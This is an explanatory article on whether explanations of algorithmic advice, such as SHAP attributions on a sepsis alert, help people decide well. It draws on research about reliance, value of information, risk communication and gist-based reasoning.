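# Do explanations of algorithmic advice help people decide well?

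## What is a decision-support algorithm, and what does it mean to explain one?

A decision-support algorithm is a program that gives a score, a prediction or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare agencies use them. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases and applies them to a new one, rather than following rules written by an expert. The calculation can have so many terms that nobody could follow it. Researchers have therefore built methods that give the user an explanation, meaning some information about how or why the model produced its output. The hope is that a doctor who can see what drove a piece of advice will be better at telling good advice from bad. Experiments can test whether this happens, and the answer depends partly on which kind of explanation the doctor sees and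 on what counts as deciding well.

### Advice to a person who decides

The Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic supplies with its electronic patient records, estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that progresses quickly. The model recalculates each patient's score through the day, and an alert appears when the score passes the threshold the hospital has chosen. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to examine, test or treat the patient. In child protection, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone phones in a concern about a child, the tool uses county records to compute a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will enter foster care within two years, and the call-screening staff decide whether to investigate. Judges in many American courts receive a score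 from the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to estimate the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again if the judge releases them before trial.

None of these programs acts on its own output. A bank's fraud filter, by contrast, makes an automated decision when it blocks a card payment within a second, without an employee looking at the case first. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI), treats collaboration between person and model as the opposite of full automation. Each should make up for the other's weaknesses, and people remain responsible for the outcome. Some laws also require them to give reasons. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a call screener who follows every score has in effect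 automated the decision while remaining responsible for it.

### A sepsis alert and its attribution

In an invented example, a hospital alert puts one patient's risk of sepsis at 30%, while the average patient on the ward has a 5% risk. Below the 30% figure, the alert lists how many percentage points each of three factors added: lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) +14, breathing rate +8, and age +3. Adding these to the average gives the patient's risk: 5 + 14 + 8 + 3 = 30.

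This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives the amount by which each input raised or lowered the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a widely used way of computing one, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations). They noticed that six existing methods, however different they looked, all described the model's output for a single case by the same kind of sum:

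$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here *f(x)* is the output for this patient, φ₀ is the output one would expect knowing nothing about the patient (the 5%), and each other φ is the share assigned to one input.

SHAP calculates each share by starting at 5%, giving the model the patient's values one at a time, and recording how far the expected output moves at each step. In this example, age always moves it by 3 points. The effects of lactate and breathing rate depend on which comes first, because in this model the two together are far worse than either alone. The expected risk is 15% if the model has only the lactate, 9% if it has only the breathing rate, and 27% if it has both. Lactate therefore adds 10 points when it comes before breathing rate and 18 when it comes after, while breathing rate adds 4 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second. SHAP averages over all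 possible orders, which gives lactate (10 + 18) / 2 = 14 points and breathing rate (4 + 12) / 2 = 8.

For any number of inputs the same averaging looks like this:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out input *i*, and *f(S)* is the expected output when the model has only that group. The bracket is the change in expected output when *i* is added to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee justify using it here with a theorem that no other division of this additive kind meets three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the output, an absent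 input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

A doctor can easily read too much into "+14". A model in which lactate always adds 14 points, regardless of breathing, would produce the same three lines, so the display doesn't show that the danger lies in the combination. Removing the lactate reading from the full set lowers the expected output from 30% to 12%, a drop of 18 points, not 14. Because the number of groups doubles with every added input, software estimates the shares, and a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. If high lactate and fast breathing usually occur together, the shortcut makes the model score combinations that hardly any real patients have.

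All of this concerns the model, so if the model has learned something false about lactate, a correct attribution will reproduce the falsehood. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, call an explanation faithful when it is truthful to how the system arrives at its recommendations, so an explanation of a bad model can still be faithful.

Explaining how an output came about is also different from interpreting what it means. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the difference with a car's warning light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. The three lines under the sepsis alert are an explanation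 in this sense. The doctor has to supply the interpretation that the patient may need antibiotics soon.

### Other kinds of explanation

For images, the usual feature attribution is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the output. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and a display of the influential regions highlighted the snow in the background. This is useful to a developer looking for faults. A coloured patch over one lung is less useful to a radiologist, because it shows which region mattered but not what about that region mattered.

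Another approach is to show similar cases. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Below the verdict were photographs of four other meals that the AI had classed as similar. In one trial, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could work out by comparing the pictures. A sepsis alert could list earlier patients with similar readings and their outcomes.

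A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input would have to change for the output to change, such as "there would have been no alert if the lactate had been normal." Haag groups these explanations with their logical opposite, "anchors", which are changes to the input that would leave the output the same.

These methods all add an explanation to a model that stays opaque. An inherently interpretable model doesn't need one, because a person can follow its calculation. For example, anyone with the Public Safety Assessment's list of points and a defendant's record can work out the score by hand. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and offer SHAP for models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

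Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have introduced explanations written in prose. Their chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before or with its answer. This reasoning may not describe how the answer arose, though it is easy to assume it does because it reads like a colleague's argument. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, built a system that takes a question and an answer and has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 construct an argument for that answer. The argument can be sensible without describing what produced the answer. Steps written before the answer are better evidence of how it arose, because they become part of the input from which the model computes it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that those steps determined the answer.

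### Liking, trusting, predicting and deciding

Researchers who test explanations have measured whether people like them, whether people trust the model more, whether they can predict its output, and whether they decide better. The purpose of decision support is to improve decisions, but this is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires the real task and people to do it. Researchers therefore often use the other measures as substitutes.

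The experiment with the meals is a good warning against this. Sixty-five participants saw two forms of explanation in turn, the similar plates and a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Most of them (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more, at 3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale. But when the AI was wrong, they got 48% of the answers right with the ingredient lists and 63% with the similar plates. When it was right, they did about equally well with either. Buçinca and colleagues also asked 183 other people only to predict what the AI would decide. These people scored 64% with either form and tended to prefer the similar plates. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in performance, and asking the first group which version they liked would have favoured the one that left more errors uncorrected. The AI was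 a mock-up and the participants were online workers, but a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split in a study of language models with 204 people. On verbal problems, a diagram of the argument helped people match their trust to the model's correctness better than plain text did, but they found the diagram more tiring and less satisfying. On visual problems, the diagram was more engaging than text, but people matched their trust to the model's correctness less well with it.

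Being able to predict a model's output seems more useful for catching its errors than liking the model, but people who can predict it may still miss them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 3,800 people in four experiments with New York apartment prices. Everyone in the main conditions got the same price predictions. Some also saw the formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and others saw a black box. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. They followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments,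 people who could see the formula corrected this price *less* than people who could not. The extra detail probably distracted them from the odd layout, since the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed it out. Liao and colleagues observe that a decision-maker needs to know when the model is likely to err, which a test of whether people can predict its output does not measure.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated moderately (r = .425) with how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 18% of the variation. But following the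 AI more often is good only when the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on advice when they should.

### Right and wrong advice

Measuring reliance requires knowing whether the advice was correct. A risk estimate of 30% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient, so suppose the alert also recommends for or against treatment, and the hospital later learns whether that recommendation was right.

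| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct decision |

The table would count a doctor as following the alert even if she had already diagnosed sepsis before it appeared and the alert changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again, and they count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This yields two rates. If a doctor starts out wrong in ten cases where the alert is right, and switches in seven, her relative AI reliance is 70%. If she starts out right in ten others where the alert is wrong, and keeps her diagnosis in four, her relative self-reliance is 40%.

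It is useful to report both numbers because an explanation can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature attributions, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Overall accuracy would obscure this difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain in accuracy can come from adopting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart.

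Two people can both rely on an AI's advice perfectly and still differ in accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI's help and can always tell whether its answer is right. Both accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, yet Avery ends up with 82% correct and Blake with 55%. The difference must come from what they do after rejecting an answer, when they still have 999 classes to choose from.

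The most demanding standard is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this depends on the kind of errors the model makes. A person can catch the model's errors only if they follow a pattern. If the errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. Participants in the apartment experiments did not meet the standard. On ordinary apartments, they were more accurate with the model than without it, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its estimate.

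When a team reaches complementary performance, the explanation may not have contributed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than both the AI alone and people alone in every condition, including the one without explanations, and explanations brought no measurable further improvement. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see only the model's prediction.

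## What does a person need to know to make an informed decision?

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the person information that the decision depends on. Researchers were studying what that information might be long before anyone tried to explain an algorithm, because doctors have to tell patients about the risks of an operation and manufacturers have to warn customers about dangerous products. In both cases the experts know far more than the patient or customer can take in, so they have to choose what to tell them.

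### Information that could change the choice

In some American courts, a doctor has told a patient enough if other doctors would have said the same. In others, the doctor must tell the patient whatever is "material" to the decision, which leaves open how to decide what is material. In *Need to Know* (2000), Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that a fact is material to the extent that learning it affects the expected utility of the patient's choice. Expected utility is the value the patient places on each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A fact that would not change any patient's choice is immaterial, even if it sounds alarming.

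Decision analysts call this quantity the value of information, meaning how much a piece of information improves the expected result of a decision:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid i\bigr]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

Here *a* is an action the person could take, *s* is the true state of affairs, *u(a,s)* is how good the result would be, and *i* is what the information turns out to be. The term before the minus sign is the best result the person can expect when choosing with the information, averaged over the possible values of *i*, and the term after it is the best they can expect without the information. If the same action is best whatever *i* is, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

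Fischhoff's medical example is carotid endarterectomy, an operation in which a surgeon clears out a narrowed artery leading to the brain to lower the risk of a stroke. To find out which of its many possible complications patients most need to hear about, the analysis simulated a population of patients, giving each one a physical condition and a set of values drawn at random from plausible ranges. All of them would have been better off with the surgery if it had no risks. The analysis then recalculated each patient's expected utility with the probability of one complication included. If the result fell below zero, that patient should decline the surgery.

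Most complications hardly matter to the decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the operation, ignoring its risks, is worth 3 points to one patient and 1.5 to another, death would be a loss of 100 points for either of them, and 2% of patients die. The risk of death takes off 2 points, so the first patient should still have the operation and the second should not. Now suppose 1% of patients get a broken tooth, which is a loss of 1 point. That risk takes off a hundredth of a point, so it could change the decision only for someone who was almost exactly undecided.

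The simulation gave these results:

| Complication | Simulated patients who should decline on learning of it |
|---|---|
| Death | 15% |
| Stroke or other neurological damage | 5% |
| Paralysis of the facial nerve | 3% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Lung damage | 0.9% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| A second operation | 0.4% |
| Tracheostomy (a breathing hole cut in the neck) | 0.2% |
| Stomach or bowel upset | 0.09% |
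| Broken teeth, liver damage, an inflamed salivary gland, kidney trouble | 0.01% each |

The risk of death should lead about 15% of candidates for this operation to decline it, the risk of stroke another 5%, and the risk of facial paralysis another 3%. The other ten complications together add about 3.5%. A doctor with only a few minutes should therefore discuss the first three risks. Fischhoff adds that candidates already know what death and stroke are, so the doctor might use most of the time to describe what living with a paralysed face is like.

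The ranking depends on the ranges of health and values that the analysts used in the simulation, and on the assumption that patients start out knowing nothing. It would change for patients who already had some idea of the risks, or if one of the important facts was too hard to explain. It covers only the risks because the analysts took the benefit of the surgery as given.

### Finding out what people know

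Analysing the decision is only the start of Fischhoff's method, which has four steps:

1. Analyse the decision, to find the facts that would most improve the choice of someone who knew nothing.
2. Find out what people already know.
3. Write a message that supplies the most important missing facts, and try it out.
4. Check whether people now understand enough to decide, and if they don't, go back to an earlier step.

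Experts tend to skip the second step because they think they know what the public is getting wrong. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) describes interviews with American householders about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. Many assumed that radon would contaminate a house for years, like toxic waste, when the problem is easy to fix. More statistics about the danger would have done little for people who believed there was no remedy. In Kenya, food safety experts couldn't understand why poultry farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for carcasses until they learned from interviews that customers were afraid of the disinfectant.

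This could also help a hospital decide what to put on an alert. A nurse who has just counted a patient's breaths learns nothing new about the patient from the "breathing rate +8" line in the sepsis attribution.

Asking people whether they have read and understood a message is a poor way to carry out the fourth step. Fischhoff describes an experiment with a chemical cleaner in which fewer than 5% of participants looked at the warning on the back label. Afterwards, 18% said they had read it, and 76% said they normally read labels. Morgan and Fischhoff recommend having people from the intended audience think aloud as they read a draft. This shows which passages they misread and what they looked for and couldn't find.

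Sometimes the analysis shows that no message would help. One of Fischhoff's projects set out to improve the notices that tell households to boil their water when a parasite called *Cryptosporidium* gets into the supply. The researchers modelled an outbreak from start to finish and found that laboratories took so long to detect the parasite that the outbreak would probably have peaked before any notice went out. Even a clear notice that everyone obeyed would not have protected the most vulnerable people. Faster tests or bottled water would have done more for them. A sepsis alert that appears after the doctor has started antibiotics also comes too late, and better wording or a better explanation would not fix that.

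### How often the alert is right

A doctor who sees a sepsis alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient has sepsis. Suppose 5% of the patients on a ward have it, and the alert goes off for 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. Many people faced with figures like these conclude that a flagged patient has about an 80% chance of sepsis. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a much lower answer:

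$$P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.04}{0.135} \approx 30\%$$

The same calculation is much easier with counts of patients. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis, and the alert catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who don't have sepsis. That makes 135 alerts, of which 40 are right, or about 30%.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies, because they are what a doctor would get by tallying patients as they came in. They help because the 95 false alarms already reflect how many patients don't have sepsis, so the reader doesn't need to remember the 5% and multiply it back in. Counts like "80 of 100 patients with sepsis and 10 of 100 without" don't help in this way, because they start with two groups of equal size and so leave out the fact that sepsis is rare. Reyna's *How People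 Make Decisions That Involve Risk* traces errors in reasoning about risk to overlapping classes of events that interfere with each other. Here the patients with sepsis and the patients with alerts overlap, and it is easy to confuse the share of sepsis patients who have alerts with the share of patients with alerts who have sepsis.

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. When the two repeated the comparison with 48 doctors and medical problems, the figures were 10% and 46%. A later meta-analysis of 35 articles by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found lower scores in both formats, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies help a good deal, but most people still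 get the answer wrong. These experiments asked people to work out a probability, not to decide what to do about it. A hospital that has already calculated the probability would do better to print the result, "about 40 of every 135 alerts are right", than to leave the calculation to the doctor.

The share of alerts that are right depends on how common sepsis is on the ward. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, and the alert still caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of other patients, it would flag 8 patients with sepsis and 99 without it. Only 8 of the 107 alerts (about 7%) would be right.

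### How likely is likely enough?

A 30% chance of sepsis is not yet a reason to give antibiotics or to withhold them. That depends on what the doctor stands to gain or lose. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has sepsis, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and *H* the harm of treating one who doesn't have it, in the same units. If the probability of sepsis is *p*, treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

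$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, which the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced to medicine in 1975. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A flagged patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, which is above the threshold. Among the 865 patients without an alert, 10 have sepsis, or about 1%, so the doctor should not act unless something else looks wrong.

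The threshold can be used to calculate the value of the alert to a doctor who has no other information. If an unnecessary treatment does 1 unit of harm and a necessary one does 4 units of good, treating all 1,000 patients would yield 50 × 4 − 950 = −750 units. Without the alert, it would therefore be better to treat nobody, which yields 0. Treating only the flagged patients yields 40 × 4 − 95 = 65 units. The value of the information in the alert is therefore 65 units per 1,000 patients, compared with a maximum of 200 if the doctor knew exactly who had sepsis.

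The same method can measure the value of any information shown beside the alert. Suppose a blood test divides the 135 flagged patients into 70 with a 34% chance of sepsis (24 cases) and 65 with a 25% chance (16 cases). The test is accurate and relevant to the diagnosis, but both groups are still above 20%, so the doctor treats everyone as before and the test has no value for this decision. A different test divides them into 60 patients, of whom 35 have sepsis, and 75, of whom 5 do. The larger group now has a 7% chance, so the doctor can leave those patients untreated. That avoids 70 unnecessary treatments but misses 5 cases, a gain of 70 − 5 × 4 = 50 units.

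The threshold is a simplification because it treats every case of sepsis as equally serious and leaves out the option of reassessing the patient an hour later, which is often sensible when the patient is close to the threshold. Someone also has to decide how many needless courses of antibiotics are as bad as one untreated infection, and medical evidence alone can't settle that.

### How sure is the number?

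In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Fischhoff retells the story in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, to argue that experts should give probabilities as numbers, or at least use words with agreed numerical meanings. A doctor who received an alert reporting a "serious possibility" of sepsis would be just as unsure what probability its makers meant.

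People who are not told a probability have to guess it, and they may base their guess on how worried the expert seems. In 2005 Fischhoff and his colleagues asked a group of public health experts how likely it was that bird flu would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff guesses that they had noticed the health experts' concern and taken it to mean that the probability was high, whereas the health experts were concerned because they expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it.

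A number is also easier to check. One patient's outcome can't prove a 30% estimate wrong, but a hospital can check whether about 30% of all the patients given that estimate turn out to have sepsis. A model that passes this test across its range of scores is well calibrated. According to research that Fischhoff cites, American rain forecasts have done well on this test, while foreign policy experts have tended to be overconfident. Calibration isn't enough by itself, though. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, a model that gave every patient a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which patients have it. Forecasters therefore also measure resolution, which is how well the scores separate patients who have the disease from those who don't.

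The number itself may be uncertain because the evidence behind it is limited. If the hospital got its 30% from following up 135 alerts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 38%, all above the treatment threshold. If it followed up only 27 alerts and found 8 correct, the interval runs from about 16% to 48%. The best estimate is still about 30%, which favours treating, but the true rate could well be under 20%, so checking more alerts could change what the hospital tells its doctors to do. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having few cases. A doctor would also want to know whether the figures come from this hospital or another one, how old they are, and how the researchers established who had sepsis.

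How much of this to pass on depends on the decision. *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) contrasts people waiting for a signal, such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane, with people choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments. The sepsis alert is a signal, so the most important information is which side of the threshold the patient falls on and how certain that is. A prediction set, a list that contains the right answer with a known frequency, might be more useful to a doctor deciding between several possible diagnoses.

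Many experts would rather leave the uncertainty out, for fear that people will misunderstand it or stop trusting them. The worry about trust seems exaggerated. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that giving the uncertainty in numbers made people less confident in the figure, which is reasonable, but they still trusted the source. The worry about misunderstanding is better founded. The European Food Safety Authority concedes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that even researchers often misread confidence intervals, and that there is too little research on how to convey uncertainty to everyone else.

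### The bottom line

Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, doubts that people decide with numbers at all, which challenges the assumption made so far that a person who has the right numbers can use them. According to her fuzzy-trace theory, which *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health* (Reyna, 2008) applies to medicine, people take in information in two forms at once. The verbatim form is the exact wording or figure, such as "30%". The gist is its bottom-line meaning, such as "this patient could well have sepsis". People don't derive the gist from the verbatim form, and they remember the gist longer.

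A person usually forms several gists of the same information. The simplest sort things into categories, typically "some" and "none", and slightly finer ones rank them as "more" or "less". According to the theory, people prefer to decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes their options, and use the exact figures only when no gist does. The gist also depends on what the number is about, so a 30% chance of sepsis is an emergency even though a 30% chance of rain hardly affects anyone's plans.

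Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, argues that people rely on gist more as they grow up and gain experience in a field. She and her followers insist that it is not a mental shortcut. Broniatowski gives the example of someone choosing between computer programs that detect malicious accounts. One program has a precision of 1.000, meaning that every account it flagged was malicious. A student picks it because no score could be higher. An experienced modeller thinks the score is too good to be true, since a program can get a perfect score by flagging only a few obvious cases.

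The theory underlies Broniatowski's distinction between explaining an output and interpreting it. He imagines a program that advises doctors on antibiotics for sore throats and coughs. It estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, the weight the model gives to each, and the sum that produced the 5–10%. From an interpretation, the doctor would learn that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, that they may have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use increases resistance and so harms other people. On this account, feature attributions such as SHAP are verbatim, because they supply only more exact figures.

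### An experiment with gist

Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, tested whether giving people the gist helps. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 205 of them. The participants used a real tool called Information Tracer to judge whether a link to a news article was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. For each link, the tool displays figures such as the number of social media platforms it has spread on, the average number of tweets per user who shared it, and the share of those tweets that came from the most active 10% of users.

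Everyone read a tutorial on how the tool calculates these figures. About half also read a section headed "The Bottom Line", which explained how the figures bear on whether a link is part of a campaign. For instance, it said that a link spreading on many platforms might be part of a campaign trying to manipulate more people, and that most links score 1 or lower on this measure. Each participant then rated one of three links. By the tool's figures, one was clearly part of a campaign, one clearly wasn't, and the third had one suspicious figure and two ordinary ones.

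People who had read the bottom line rated the clearly coordinated link higher, and the uncoordinated link lower, than the others did. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained (p = 0.03). Their ratings were no higher overall, so the extra section hadn't made them more suspicious of everything. But they didn't separate the ambiguous link from the clearly coordinated one, and they were more inclined than the other group to call the ambiguous link part of a campaign. Gleaves and Broniatowski think the theory predicts this, since people sort things into "possibly a campaign" and "not a campaign". Losing the difference between "possibly" and "definitely" could be a serious fault for a moderator who has to decide whether to delete something.

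The experiment doesn't settle whether gist works better than exact figures, because the group that got the gist also got more information. The basic tutorial didn't include whether a high score was a good or a bad sign. Telling people this may have helped because they lacked that fact, as Fischhoff would have predicted without any theory of memory. The gist group also had more to read, and the researchers couldn't measure how long anyone spent reading. The "correct" answers came from the same figures that people learned to interpret in the tutorial, so participants did well by agreeing with the tool, whether or not they caught real campaigns.

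What the result means for professionals is even less clear. An experienced investigator of misinformation already knows that a burst of posts from a few accounts is suspicious, and might learn nothing from the extra section. She might also have reasons to read the figures differently, and a ready-made interpretation could then hinder her. The participants who reported more experience in data science can't stand in for such professionals, because they scored lower than other participants on a test of mathematical ability, despite rating their own ability higher. Gleaves and Broniatowski suggest repeating the study with computer scientists and with journalists who cover misinformation.

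### Exact numbers or their meaning?

A randomised experiment on sex education by Reyna and Britain Mills (2014) provides better evidence for gist. They added an emphasis on simple categorical points, such as that it only takes one exposure to catch HIV, to an existing course for adolescents. The modified course still taught the actual probabilities, which are low. Its students did better than a control group on 17 of 26 outcomes, and on 9 of them they also did better than students on the original course. Many of the outcomes were the students' own reports of what they did or intended to do. The result still suggests that accurate probabilities are not enough, because both versions of the course taught them.

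Teachers and researchers in sex education agree on the outcome they want, but patients considering a carotid operation don't all want the same thing. In the simulation, the same risk of death was a reason to decline for about 15% of patients and not for the rest, because their health and values differed. A surgeon who called the risk "low" would have led those 15% to have an operation they should have refused, and one who called it "serious" might have deterred people who should have had it. A gist contains a judgement about what matters, so when people disagree about that, they need the number to judge for themselves.

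The same problem affects Broniatowski's antibiotics example. Whether a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection amounts to "virtually nil" depends on the action threshold. For a healthy adult with a sore throat, it probably does. For a patient with a weak immune system, antibiotics might do twenty times as much good if the infection is bacterial as they do harm if it isn't. The threshold would then be about 5%, so the same estimate would be a reason to prescribe. Broniatowski notes that an expert doctor might prescribe anyway for an especially vulnerable patient, but a doctor who saw only the word "nil" couldn't tell that the case was close.

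Reyna and decision analysts disagree about more than whether to use words or numbers. Under expected utility, enough small harms can outweigh a large benefit, and she doubts that people think this way or always should. In her view, any amount of minor discomfort differs in kind from unbearable pain. In practice, the two approaches may often pick out the same facts. The carotid analysis added up everything and ended with death, stroke and a paralysed face, the complications a patient thinking in broad categories would probably have asked about first.

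Neither side wants to do without what the other offers. Fischhoff accepts that a short account of the gist can give decision-makers a great deal, as long as they can ask for more. Designers working from fuzzy-trace theory often keep the figures. *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* describes a leaflet on bowel cancer screening that put the gist and the figures side by side, as in "most people [98 out of 100]". A sepsis alert could do the same and add the hospital's treatment threshold: "High risk: 30%. This hospital usually treats above 20%." A doctor could then adjust the threshold for her patient, which she could not do from "high risk" alone. If she finds that the patient has failing kidneys, so that the antibiotic would do only twice as much good as harm, the threshold rises to 33% and the alert is no longer a reason to treat.

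## What must hold for an explanation to improve a decision?

The line "This hospital usually treats above 20%" helps a doctor because she may not know the hospital's threshold and it affects what she should do. By contrast, software computes the three lines of a feature attribution from the patient's lactate, breathing rate and age, which are already in the record, and from the risk estimate, which is already on the screen. To improve her decision, the attribution has to give her something useful that she couldn't get from these alone. It should describe the model faithfully, because a false account could lead her to accept a bad prediction or reject a good one. It also has to make the advice easier to check, or she may as well assess the patient without it. Researchers disagree about how strictly each of these conditions applies.

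### What would an ideal reasoner learn?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with a reasoner who makes no mistakes. She has all the patient's readings and the model's prediction, and she knows how often each combination of them goes with sepsis. An explanation can't change her estimate, because software computes it from things she already has:

$$z = E(x, \hat{y}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = P(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

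Here *x* is the patient's readings, *ŷ* is the prediction, *z* is the explanation, and *s* is whether the patient has sepsis. The readings and prediction together determine the explanation, so also seeing the explanation does not change the probability of sepsis or the best action. The explanation's value of information is therefore zero. If the clinician has all the model's inputs, the prediction's value of information is also zero, since the model computed it from the same readings.

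An explanation can help only if the person isn't making full use of the information she already has, and no doctor uses it perfectly. A nurse at the end of a shift may overlook the breathing rate, and an alert that lists it will bring it to her attention. A doctor may have noticed every reading but not have time to weigh them all. She can compare the listed factors with the ones she expected, and use the match to judge how likely the model is to be right. A student who doesn't know how lactate relates to infection can't make that comparison. To help him, the explanation would have to include information about the outcome itself, such as how often the model is right about similar patients.

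The same reasoning gives designers a way to find out whether an explanation could help before they show it to anyone. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

$$\text{possible gain} = R_X - R_\varnothing \qquad \text{room left} = R_X - R_{A} \qquad \text{actual effect} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

*R* is the expected result for an ideal reasoner. With subscript *X* she has the readings, with ∅ only the overall rate of the disease, and with *A* only the decisions doctors made without an explanation. *B* is the result real people achieve in an experiment. Suppose an ideal reasoner could get 65 units of benefit per 1,000 patients from the readings and 60 from the doctors' decisions alone. The readings then contain only 5 units' worth of information that the decisions don't already reflect, so there is little for an explanation to reveal.

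Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Almost none of the explanations added information to what people's own judgements already reflected, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, a task they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

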